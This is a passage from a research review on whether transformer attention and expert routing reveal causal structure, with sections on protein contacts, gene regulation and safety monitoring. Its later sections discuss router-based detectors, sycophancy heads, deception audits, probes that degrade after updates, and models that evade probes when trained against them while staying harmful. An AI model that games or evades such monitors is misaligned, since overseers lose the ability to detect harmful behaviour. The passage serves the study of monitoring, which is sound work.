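| Three possible causes | 47% | 41% | 4.5% |
| Chain of causes | 46% | 46% | 9.3% |
| One cause that is rarely active | 9.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Robot pushing a block | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| Ball-and-paddle game | 16% | 10% | 3.6% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so attention was close to useless in the first three systems. The error of 9.9% is no better, because the cause in that system was active less than 10% of the time, so always answering "no" would have done about as well. Gradients were more accurate overall but also failed on the chain. These results concern causes at single moments, which are harder to find than a graph that holds throughout the data.

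Attention did much better in a test of TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular foundation models*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) simulated hundreds of systems with 5 to 12 variables and measured how much attention the target column gave to each of the others. In layer 10, this attention ranked direct causes above other variables with an AUROC of 0.94 for categorical targets and 0.98 for numerical ones. By the last layer, direct causes each received 28% of the attention on average, while indirect causes and unrelated variables each received 8%.

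The results depended heavily on the choice of layer and weights. Most of the first four layers were near chance, and one ranked the causes well below the other variables, with an AUROC of 0.19. Single heads were also near chance at detecting causal links between the predictor columns, although the six heads of a layer together carried some information. A reader without the true graph would not have known which layer to trust.

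Li and colleagues always used the last variable in the causal order as the target, so no table contained any of the target's effects. In such a table, the direct causes are also the best predictors, and a model that looks only for good predictors will find them. Suppose we add to the electricity example a meter reading $X_3$ that equals demand plus an error with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction of demand from temperature and meter is $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_3$, which gives the effect four times the weight of the cause. Repeating the TabPFN test with effects in the table would show whether its attention can tell the two apart. (*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) also extracted causal information from TabPFN, but with a trained decoder that reads the hidden states of the middle layers, not the attention weights.)

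### Granger causality and intervention

Many studies of attention in time series use "cause" in a sense that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. A variable *Granger-causes* another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining data already allow. Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, give the usual index,

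$$\ln \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_U^2},$$

where $\sigma_U^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors with all variables and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance when the model leaves out the candidate cause.

Suppose the power company predicts current demand from thermometer readings taken an hour ago and has no record of the true temperature. If the readings reduce the error variance from 2 to 1, the index is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the thermometer Granger-causes demand. But warming the thermometer by hand would not change demand. If the company adds the true temperature to its records, the index falls to about zero. So the index depends on which variables the company records, unlike the effect of warming the thermometer.

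Granger causality and direct causation can coincide. Wang, Wang and Huang cite a 2010 result by White and Lu that, if hidden influences meet the condition in the table above, a variable that does not Granger-cause another also has no direct effect on it, apart from exceptional cases. Wang, Wang and Huang's own theorem uses faithfulness to remove the exceptions. Both causal conclusions depend on the assumptions about hidden influences, and better prediction alone would not be enough to support them.

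Mahesh and colleagues block the attention to one variable at a time in a trained transformer and use the increase in error as their index, rather than the raw attention weights. On simulated linear data with 4 to 10 variables, this index had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for ordinary regression. The index can overstate a variable's importance because they do not retrain the model after blocking that variable, and a retrained model might have obtained the same information from another one.

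### What a causal claim from attention has to state

A causal claim needs evidence of which variable affects the other, because correlations alone often fit either direction. Time order can provide this evidence if measurements are frequent enough to separate a cause from its effect. Interventions can provide it without time order, and assigning them at random also breaks their link with hidden common causes. Studies that infer gene regulation from attention weights often have only snapshots of cells, which makes the direction hard to establish.

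Without interventions, a researcher making a causal claim also has to rule out hidden common causes. The data alone can't confirm that there are none, so the researcher should name the most plausible unrecorded causes and explain why they don't matter. For electricity demand, these might include holidays or the price of power.

The candidate causes must also vary separately, which a researcher can check by predicting each one from the others. If the temperature predicts the thermometer reading almost perfectly, the researcher should make a claim about the two together, without estimating how much each contributes. Data from different conditions, such as a week when the thermometer was faulty, may help separate them.

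Finally, a researcher needs a reason to think that a large weight in this particular model corresponds to an arrow. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues provides one for their two-layer model, but no comparable theorem covers a large language model trained on ordinary text. Without a proof, a researcher can train the same architecture on simulated data with a known graph and count how many arrows the weights recover. The simulation should include effects of the target, near copies and hidden causes, because a test without them would make attention look more reliable than it is. Success would support using the weights to choose which variables to test by experiment, but it would not prove that the arrows are right in the real data.

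## Checking attention weights against biological measurements

Simulated data come with a known answer but may be easier than real data. In two areas of biology, researchers can check attention weights against experimental measurements made independently of any neural network. The weights are fairly good at showing which parts of a protein touch, but much worse at showing which genes control which.

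### Why touching residues evolve together

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters and call each position a residue. Because the chain folds, two residues far apart in the string can end up side by side. A *contact map* records which pairs touch, which usually means they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 millionths of a millimetre) of each other in the experimentally determined structure.

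Residues that touch constrain each other's evolution. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 10 sits against a negatively charged one at position 60, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 10 negative weakens the protein unless position 60 becomes positive. Related proteins in other species therefore tend to have opposite charges at these positions, though which position is positive can vary. In an alignment, which lists many related sequences one above the other, the columns for these two positions are correlated.

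Two positions can also be correlated because both touch a third. Classical methods such as *Potts models* therefore estimate which pairs remain linked after accounting for all the other positions.

Protein language models are transformers trained on millions of protein sequences, usually to predict hidden residues. Most process one sequence at a time, without an alignment. A hidden residue is easier to predict from the residues it touches, so training favors attention heads that connect them.

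### Contacts in attention weights

In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues examined five protein language models that had received no information about shape. For each head, they counted how many of the residue pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 were contacts. In the best head of each model, between 44.5% and 63.2% of these pairs were contacts, compared with 1.3% of all pairs in the dataset.

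Choosing the best heads on the same data used to score them inflates the result, but chance differences among a few hundred heads can't plausibly turn 1.3% into 63%. A better objection is that contacts are more common between residues fairly close along the chain, so a head that merely favoured such positions would also beat 1.3%.

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) uses a stricter test. It counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart and scores heads on proteins not used to choose them. For a protein of 100 residues, a method's precision is the share of its 50 most likely pairs that are real contacts. The main model, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, has 660 heads. Thorstenson ranked them on ten proteins with known structures and averaged the ten best with equal weights.

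The rival method, the *categorical Jacobian*, replaces each residue with each of the 19 other amino acids and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. Pairs of positions with a strong response count as likely contacts. For a protein of 100 residues, this takes about 1,900 runs of the model, compared with one for the attention average.

A model may do well on a protein because its training data included close relatives, a problem known as *leakage*. Thorstenson started with 553 proteins whose structures became public after the release of ESM-2's training data, and removed those with a close match in a large sequence database. Only 56 remained, of which 39 were long enough to use. Thorstenson used ten to choose the attention heads and the other 29 to test them.

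| Method, on the 29 test proteins | Precision |
|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | 0.163 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30% of layers | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.369 |
| Single best head | 0.396 |
| Regression on all heads, fitted to 50 proteins | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten chosen heads | 0.459 |

The choice of heads matters far more than how one combines them. Choosing them also requires some proteins with known structures, which the Jacobian does not need. Selecting heads failed on ProGen2, which processes sequences only from left to right. The average of the chosen heads scored just 0.112 on that model, even on an older and easier benchmark.

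On that older benchmark, which does not exclude relatives of the training proteins, ESM-2's precision was 0.762 with the attention average and 0.733 with the Jacobian. Precision therefore fell by 30 and 36 points, respectively, on the leakage-free proteins. Thorstenson treats these drops as upper limits on the effect of leakage, because the newer proteins may also be harder. The two datasets also use distances between different atoms, which could explain part of the drop. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 beat the smaller one by 2.8 points on the older benchmark but by only 0.4 on the leakage-free proteins, which also hints at memorisation.

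### Renaming the amino acids

Even on unfamiliar proteins, then, nearly half of the pairs that the chosen heads pick out are real contacts. This result doesn't show how the model finds them. It might infer them from correlations between positions, as Potts models do, or it might recognise patterns of particular amino acids.

*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) tests this by renaming amino acids consistently throughout a protein family. For example, every K might become W and every E become G. If K at position 10 used to occur with E at position 60, W now occurs with G, and the correlation is as strong as before. Batra and Keluskar prove that two classical methods must therefore find the same contacts when fitted to the renamed alignment.

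The table shows the share of each method's original predicted contacts that it still predicted after renaming. In the last column, amino acids swapped names only with chemically similar ones, and those without a similar partner kept their names.

| Method | All 20 renamed at random | Renamed among similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
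| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Classical method | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the protein cytochrome c, renaming among similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 residues, and ESM-2 kept 70% of its contacts. With random substitutions at the same 76 positions, it kept about 1%, so the number of changed residues doesn't explain the difference between the columns. Random renaming also lowered ESM-2's precision on the protein ubiquitin from 0.737 to 0.053, while the classical method stayed at 0.316. Larger versions of ESM-2 did no better with random renaming.

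Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact predictions are not evidence that a model computes contacts from coevolution. The test is partly unfair to ESM-2, though. ESM-2 takes a single sequence as input, so anything it learned about coevolution must be stored in its parameters in terms of the actual amino acids. A Potts model fitted to the original alignment would also fail on renamed sequences. MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because its input is the whole renamed alignment, which preserves every correlation. It lost 85% of its contacts, so it can't be relying mainly on those correlations.

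Memory of whole sequences doesn't explain the results either. Renaming amino acids as similar ones changed 64 of ubiquitin's 76 residues and produced a sequence that doesn't occur in nature, yet ESM-2 kept about two thirds of its contacts. The models seem to have learned patterns that tolerate some chemically similar substitutions. This tolerance varies by protein. The same kind of renaming left only 7% of the contacts in protein G.

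The study covers nine short proteins and doesn't test Thorstenson's average of chosen heads. The two studies support the data claim that certain heads track contacts in natural proteins, including unfamiliar ones, but not the model claim that these networks infer contacts from coevolution. The difference matters to someone designing an artificial protein with unusual combinations of amino acids, because the weights may be much less accurate for that protein.

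### Regulation, co-expression and gene silencing

A cell *expresses* a gene when it makes RNA copies of it. Some genes carry the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. This effect of one gene on another is called *regulation*, and it has a direction. Two genes are *co-expressed* if their expression rises and falls together across cells. Regulation can produce co-expression, but so can a shared cause. For instance, many genes that don't regulate one another become active when a cell prepares to divide.

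Gene-silencing experiments can distinguish these cases. Researchers use CRISPR interference to lower the expression of one gene, then measure which other genes' expression changes. A gene that changes may be a direct target of the silenced gene or several steps downstream.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the expression profiles of millions of cells, with genes as tokens. Researchers often treat the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether attention recovers known regulatory links and whether it predicts the effects of silencing genes.

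Attention recovers some known links between transcription factors and their target genes. Kendiukhov checked it against TRRUST, a database of experimentally supported pairs. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, attention in layer 13 of Geneformer ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, where 0.5 is chance, and all nine scored above 0.5. In a broader test on retinal cells, with 54 transcription factors, the average was only 0.559.

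It is less clear what this signal consists of. In K562, a line of leukaemia cells, attention's AUROC for known links fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that the genes' expression statistics could predict. The same correction lowered co-expression's AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.62. In a separate analysis, correcting for how strongly each pair of genes is co-expressed left 97% of attention's signal. Attention therefore captures more than co-expression, but it depends heavily on properties of single genes, such as how active they are.

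The preprint of this study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), drew a stronger negative conclusion, as its title shows. The journal version limits that conclusion to predicting the effects of silencing. The preprint also used 500 brain cells to compare attention with two methods designed to infer gene networks. All three scored between 0.52 and 0.53, so attention did about as well as the specialised methods, but none did much better than guessing.

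### Attention and simple gene statistics

For the second test, Kendiukhov used a large silencing experiment on K562 cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by attention score and checked whether the genes that changed came near the top. He had already chosen layer 13 using brain data. The simple alternatives were each gene's average expression, its variance across cells and its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which the measurement detects no copies of it. The table also shows a repeat of the test on the retinal cells, with more than 1,100 silenced genes.

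| Used to rank the genes | K562 AUROC | Retinal cell AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Co-expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Average, variance and dropout rate together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

(The K562 figure for variance comes from a smaller set of 151 silenced genes.)

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order regardless of which gene was silenced. The ranking contains no information about which genes regulate which, but it predicts which genes change far better than attention does. Some genes register as changed after almost any intervention because they are very active or vary a lot, so a score that favours them will look accurate even if it doesn't reflect regulation.

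In the retinal cells, attention clearly beat co-expression but added practically nothing to the three gene statistics. With co-expression as the only baseline, the result might have been mistaken for evidence of regulation. Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with five similar genes that did not. Attention's AUROC then fell to 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in the retinal cells, and attention still added nothing to the gene statistics.

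The attention weights add nothing to predictions of the effects of silencing, but they may still contain information about regulation. Silencing a regulator may barely change the expression of a real target because other genes compensate. Correcting for variance could also hide some real signal, since a gene's expression varies partly because its regulators vary.

Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes with known regulatory links to check that the analysis could detect regulation at all. Adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. This shows that the analysis can detect regulation, but the test was easy because the simulation had equalised the genes' variances, which removed the strongest competing predictor.

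### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recovered known links, then disabled the best ones. If these heads carried the regulatory information used to predict the effects of silencing genes, disabling them should have made the predictions worse. The AUROC was 0.704 with all heads active, 0.703 without the best 20 and 0.701 without the best 50. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the network and probably lies outside the attention patterns.

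The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The AUROC is computed from attention scores, not from Geneformer's predictions, so it can't show what those predictions depend on. The starting AUROC of 0.704 is also layer 13's score. If the scores after each removal also come from layer 13, removing anything beyond that layer could not have changed them. This would explain why the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 after disabling every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward block in layer 15. The known links were also easiest to recover from late layers, so many of the best heads may lie beyond layer 13.

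A version of the experiment on scGPT let each removal affect all later layers and scored how well the model recovered known links. Disabling the 20 heads that best matched the database lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain, compared with 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 for 20 random heads. These differences were within the variation between random sets, so the best-matching heads were no more important than random ones.

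### A model with more favourable results

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) reports much better agreement between attention weights and biological measurements. The paper's model receives a description of the DNA around a silenced site and the expression of 2,361 genes in a cell. One of its attention layers connects each gene to 896 short stretches of that DNA, so the weights should show which stretches control the gene.

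Ota compared attention weights with measured binding sites of CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA into loops. Across 28 silenced genes, the tenth of the DNA with the most attention contained about 77% of the CTCF sites, or 7.67 times as many as expected by chance. Attention between genes also matched experiments. Of the 100 genes with the most attention from GFI1B, a gene that regulates blood development, 28 were among the 100 that changed most when researchers silenced GFI1B, compared with about four expected by chance.

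These agreements are far too strong to be accidents, but Ota tested them only against chance. The DNA description comes from Enformer, an earlier model trained on measurements of genome function (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026, *Transformer models in genomics*). Ota acknowledges that Enformer's output already encodes the positions of regulatory elements, but argues that later layers transform this information substantially. Comparing the results with those of an untrained attention layer applied to the same description would show how much the training added. Another simple baseline would choose the stretches nearest the start of each gene, where regulatory elements are common.

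For GFI1B, the obvious baseline is a list of genes that change after almost any silencing. Given Kendiukhov's results, that list might also contain many of the 28 genes. Ota argues that comparing accuracy with other methods would be ill-posed because no other method has the same inputs and output, but baselines like this one don't need the same inputs.

As Ota describes the training, the model receives a silenced cell's expression profile and must output that profile relative to the average of unsilenced cells. Subtracting that average from the input would give almost exactly the right answer without any knowledge of gene regulation. The average correlation of 0.84 between predictions and measurements for five held-out genes is therefore weak evidence that the model learned what silencing does.

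When Ota simulated silencing a gene by setting its expression to zero, the predicted changes correlated at only about 0.07 with the experimental ones. Ota attributes this to the extreme input, which is unlike the training data. That may be right, but this test comes closest to the causal question. Gradients correlated much better with the experimental effects (0.82 on average), but Ota again did not compare them with simple gene statistics.

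### Why contacts are easier than regulation

If residue 10 touches residue 60, then 60 touches 10, so Thorstenson could average the attention in both directions without losing information about contact. For regulation, a method must also work out which gene acts on which, which is hard to do from snapshots of cells. The preprint of Kendiukhov's study used an estimated order of cells along their development to check 56 known pairs of regulators and targets, and only 12 pairs changed in the expected order.

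Contacts between residues also leave a more specific trace in protein sequences than gene regulation leaves in expression data. Related proteins have accumulated substitutions over millions of years, and because the protein must stay folded, particular pairs of positions tend to change together. Gene expression reflects many influences that affect hundreds of genes at once, such as cell type and cell division. A model can predict expression well from these shared causes without representing which genes regulate which. Correlations between residues have indirect causes too, but the physical structure limits which residues can touch.

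The reference data also differ in quality. An experimentally determined structure shows nearly every contact in a protein, but the TRRUST database lists only a fraction of real regulatory links, so a correct prediction may count as an error. Gene-silencing experiments cover many more genes but mix direct effects with indirect ones. Some of attention's poor performance on regulation may therefore come from flaws in the reference data.

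### A procedure for new claims

A researcher making a similar claim in another field should first choose the heads or layers using data separate from the data that will test the claim. With hundreds of heads, some will match any set of measurements by chance. The separate dataset need not be large, since ten labelled proteins were enough for Thorstenson.

The test data should exclude close relatives of both the training data and the data used to choose the heads. For proteins, relatives are those with similar sequences, and a stricter test would also exclude proteins with similar folds. For gene regulation, pairs that involve the same silenced gene are relatives, so they should all stay on the same side of the split. Kendiukhov also tried keeping each responding gene on one side, so that a model could not succeed just by learning which genes respond easily.

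The researcher also needs a baseline that uses no attention. In gene regulation, the variance of each gene was a hard baseline to beat. For proteins, the natural choice is a classical method that uses a sequence alignment. Thorstenson's comparison on the 29 leakage-free proteins doesn't include such a method, so it shows that attention beats another method applied to the same model, but not that it beats methods without a language model.

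Finally, the researcher should measure what attention adds to the baseline on the test data:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline and attention}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline}).$$

A score can do well by itself without adding anything to the baseline, as in the silencing experiments, and even a score that does poorly by itself can add something. If $\Delta$ is clearly above zero, the weights carry information about the measurements that the baseline lacks. This is evidence about causes only if the measurements come from interventions, such as silencing held-out genes.

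## Judging safety claims based on routing

Some researchers use gates to judge whether a language model will behave safely. They might claim that a certain expert handles refusals, or that the model is honest when the router rarely chooses certain experts. Most of these claims are about the model itself, since developers want to know how it tends to respond under given conditions. A well-tested claim about the model may therefore be enough, without evidence that the gates match anything in the outside world.

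Claims about intent need more evidence. If blocking some experts makes false answers rarer, those experts contribute to the false answers, but the model may not have known the right answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that earlier honesty benchmarks often fail to distinguish a lack of knowledge from deception. Claims about untested situations also need more evidence, because an expert that matters for refusing short questions may not matter during a long task.

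### Router scores and unsafe requests

Yang, Ding and colleagues (*Reading, Not Manipulating*, 2026) tested whether router scores can be used to detect unsafe requests that combine an image with a question. They used Kimi-VL-A3B and a version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the model with the "medical" experts. A linear classifier takes as input the scores of every expert in every layer at the last token of each request. The system refuses if the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.4 that the request is unsafe. For Qwen, the classifier has only 6,145 parameters, one for each expert score plus a constant.

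The table shows how often each system refused safe requests and how often it answered unsafe ones.

| | Qwen alone | Qwen with detector | Kimi alone | Kimi with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests refused | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Answered: unsafe only in combination | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Answered: unsafe image, safe question | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| Answered: safe image, unsafe question | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
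| Answered: both unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

With the detector in place, neither model answered any of the unsafe requests in two other collections. The detector evidently doesn't flag everything unfamiliar, although one that did would have done equally well on these requests. On ordinary exam questions with images, accuracy fell from 43.0% for both models to 41.5% for Qwen and 37.0% for Kimi. If wrongful refusals explain the drop, the detector blocked about 3.5% of these questions for Qwen and 14% for Kimi.

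The results support a claim about the router scores as a whole, but not about particular "safety experts". A detector using 64 random experts per layer was almost as accurate as one using the 64 with the largest coefficients. When Yang and colleagues raised the scores of experts associated with refusing, Qwen's overall error rate fell only from 33.6% to 32.1%, and Kimi's hardly changed. A classifier using Qwen's final hidden states was nearly as accurate as the router-based one (5.3% error against 4.4%), so the information isn't specific to routing.

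The detector also depended on having training examples of the relevant kind of danger. When the training data left out unsafe images paired with safe questions, Qwen answered 83.4% of such requests, about as many as with no detector. The main experiments did not include a control task with random labels, an untrained router, a retrained model or any reading of the scores while the model was answering.

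### Attention heads and agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether sycophantic models fail to detect the error or detect it and agree anyway. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each of 12 models by how much their output differed between users' correct and incorrect opinions, and again by how much it differed between true and false statements about other facts, with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the 12 models, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

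Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with outputs of similar size had smaller effects. This is good evidence that the shared heads help the model resist a user's error. It fits less well with Pandey's conclusion that the same heads drive agreement, because zeroing them should then have reduced agreement. The accuracy check is uninformative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after, as it would by guessing if half the statements were true.

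*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found heads with the opposite effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs on a plain version of the prompt reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers had selected sycophantic examples, so any disturbance could only lower it. Both groups could be called "sycophancy heads", and a developer who silenced the wrong group would increase sycophancy.

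Pandey also compared models before and after further training, a check that most studies omit. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Zeroing heads was uninformative in models this large, probably because other components compensate, so the evidence there comes from other interventions. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies the same kind of self-repair as a limit on what removing heads can achieve.

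All of Pandey's tests used single questions, not conversations. The paper uses "lying" to mean a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and explicitly excludes intent. Pandey presents the heads as a research tool and says they aren't yet reliable enough for a monitor. Probes trained on sycophancy recognised false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth.

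### Experts that keep answers close to a document

A model that answers questions from a document should follow the document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for experts connected with this behaviour. They gave models questions with and without a passage containing the answer and compared how often each expert was active on the question's tokens. Each expert's score was the difference between the two rates, so an expert active on 30% of these tokens with the passage and 12% without it would score 0.18. They then made the router favour the highest-scoring experts and avoid the lowest-scoring ones.

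The next table shows the share of answers that followed the document before and after steering, for three of the five tests. The last row is an ordinary reading test that served as a control.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28% → 45% | 74% → 88% | 40% → 45% |
| Document lacks the answer | 47% → 59% | 37% → 43% | 26% → 38% |
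| Document contains altered facts (MQuake) | 81% → 97% | 83% → 97% | 97% → 94% |
| Ordinary reading test | 95% → 95% | 95% → 98% | 84% → 83% |

The improvements on new datasets support the claim that steering these experts usually makes answers follow the document more closely. The way Fayyaz and colleagues chose the experts is weaker evidence of what those experts do. Adding a passage also moves the question to a later position and repeats some of the question's words, and an expert could respond to either change. Including an irrelevant passage of the same length in the comparison would help separate these explanations. The main results compare steered models only with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether steering randomly chosen experts that are used equally often would have helped.

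The same method increased safe responses by up to 20% when it used contrasts between safe and unsafe responses. Steering had a much smaller effect in Yang and colleagues' study, perhaps because they added a fixed amount to the experts' scores, while Fayyaz and colleagues moved the chosen experts to the top of the ranking. The two studies also used different models and data.

### An audit with invented numbers

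Suppose a researcher wants a signal for deceptive answers in a model with 1,024 experts, 32 in each of 32 layers. The researcher collects 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers and tests each expert for a difference in use at the 1% significance level. Even if no expert were connected with deception, about ten would pass, since 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.24. If 26 pass, chance could account for about ten of them. The number that pass by chance can vary widely, because experts in a layer compete for the same tokens and their results aren't independent. Repeating the tests many times, with the labels reshuffled each time, would show how much it varies.

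The researcher tests the 26 experts on fresh answers, again at the 1% level. Of ten chance findings, only about 0.1 would pass a second time on average. Fourteen experts pass, but so would any expert that responds to a flaw shared by both datasets. For example, if the deceptive answers all came from prompts that told the model to lie, the experts may respond to the instruction rather than to the deception. The researcher therefore adds deceptive answers that no one requested and honest answers to prompts that mention lying. Nine experts still pass.

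Blocking these nine experts reduces deceptive answers on the test prompts from 50% to 32%. Blocking other sets of nine that handle as many tokens leaves the rate between 46% and 51%. The researcher can now say that the model relies on these nine experts when it deceives on such prompts.

Suppose an alarm based on the experts flags 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, and that 1% of answers in ordinary use are deceptive. For 10,000 answers, the results would be as follows.

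| Invented numbers | Signal fires | Signal stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 answers the signal flags, 90 are deceptive, or about 15%. For half of the flagged answers to be deceptive, the signal would have to flag no more than 0.9% of honest answers. It could still be useful for choosing which answers to review, because reviewers would find 90 of the 100 deceptive answers by reading 585 instead of 10,000. Blocking every flagged answer would be much harder to justify, because 495 of them are honest.

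The same arithmetic applies to published detectors. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark in which four fifths of the categories are unsafe. If only 1% of real requests were unsafe, a detector with a false refusal rate of 5.5% would refuse more than five safe requests for every unsafe one it received.

Checking every token can also cause more false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent across tokens. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold and report the error rates for whole answers.

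### When the signal stays quiet

In the invented audit, 10 of the 9,415 quiet answers are deceptive, so a quiet signal lowers the probability of deception from 1% to about 0.1%. This depends on the signal catching 90% of deceptive answers. If the model deceived through other components in a new situation and the signal caught only 20%, a quiet signal would lower the probability only to 0.8%.

Models appear to represent deception in many ways at once. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained a probe to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments, removed the direction it used from the hidden states, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. The models may not use all these directions to produce their answers, but a monitor that reads only one of them could miss information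 carried by the others.

A signal tested on prompts may also fail during long answers, since routing on a prompt doesn't always predict routing on the answer. An auditor could measure error rates separately for the beginning, middle and end of long answers, and for each kind of task the model will perform. Whole categories should be absent from the training data, as in the test where Yang and colleagues left out one kind of unsafe request.

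### After further training

A model retrained from scratch needs a completely new audit, because its experts may divide the tokens differently. Smaller updates can also make a signal unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of two language models to detect harmful prompts, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models and applied the same probes again.

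Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for only about 2% of the probes. Fine-tuning with adapters did so for between 43% and 54% of them, and about 14% fell below an AUROC of 0.70. These figures come from 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and seed. They cover only two models and a few adapters, so the evidence is narrower than it looks.

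A small loss in AUROC can accompany a larger loss in detection at the low false alarm rates where a monitor has to operate. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUROC loss across all updates was only 0.024, yet at a false alarm rate of 1% the probes typically caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful prompts.

Duan found that probes for unsafe requests were the most stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for personal information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. But it found clear damage after refusal training on XSTest, the dataset Duan used for the most stable probes. A developer therefore can't tell from what a monitor detects whether it will still work after an update.

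The information usually remains in a different form. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, and aligning the new hidden states with the old ones, which required no new labels, repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's repair test. Duan didn't test router scores, which are a linear function of the hidden states. Similar changes could therefore affect them, but we don't know how often.

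After the update to Llama-3.3, mostly the same heads detected a user's error, but the model was far less likely to agree with the user. A signal may still detect the same thing after an update but relate differently to the model's behaviour, so the audit should measure both.

### Training against the signal

Developers may also want to penalise a warning signal during training, so that the model learns to avoid the behaviour it indicates. The model may instead learn to continue the behaviour without triggering the signal, much as Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers kept using gender while giving gender words almost no attention.

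*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models that complied with harmful requests by penalising hidden states that a probe classified as harmful. When the probe stayed fixed, the hidden states moved to the side of its boundary classified as harmless, but the model remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before.

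The improved models rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A monitor that checks for activity in a "refusal expert" could therefore wrongly flag a harmless answer as compliance with a harmful request.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model to prefer responses that a probe rated as less toxic. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and newly trained probes still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926. When they used a text classifier instead of a probe, toxic responses fell to 11%, but new probes reached an AUROC of only 0.770. These results come from one seed and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% could easily be chance.

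These experiments used probes on hidden states. A penalty on using certain experts might be even easier to evade, because the router could send the same tokens to other experts that do nearly the same thing. A developer who trains against a signal should test the behaviour directly and keep a second signal out of training. Wehner and Fritz kept some probes out of training, and these reached an AUROC of 0.938 after the model was trained against a single probe.

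### Advantages of routing signals

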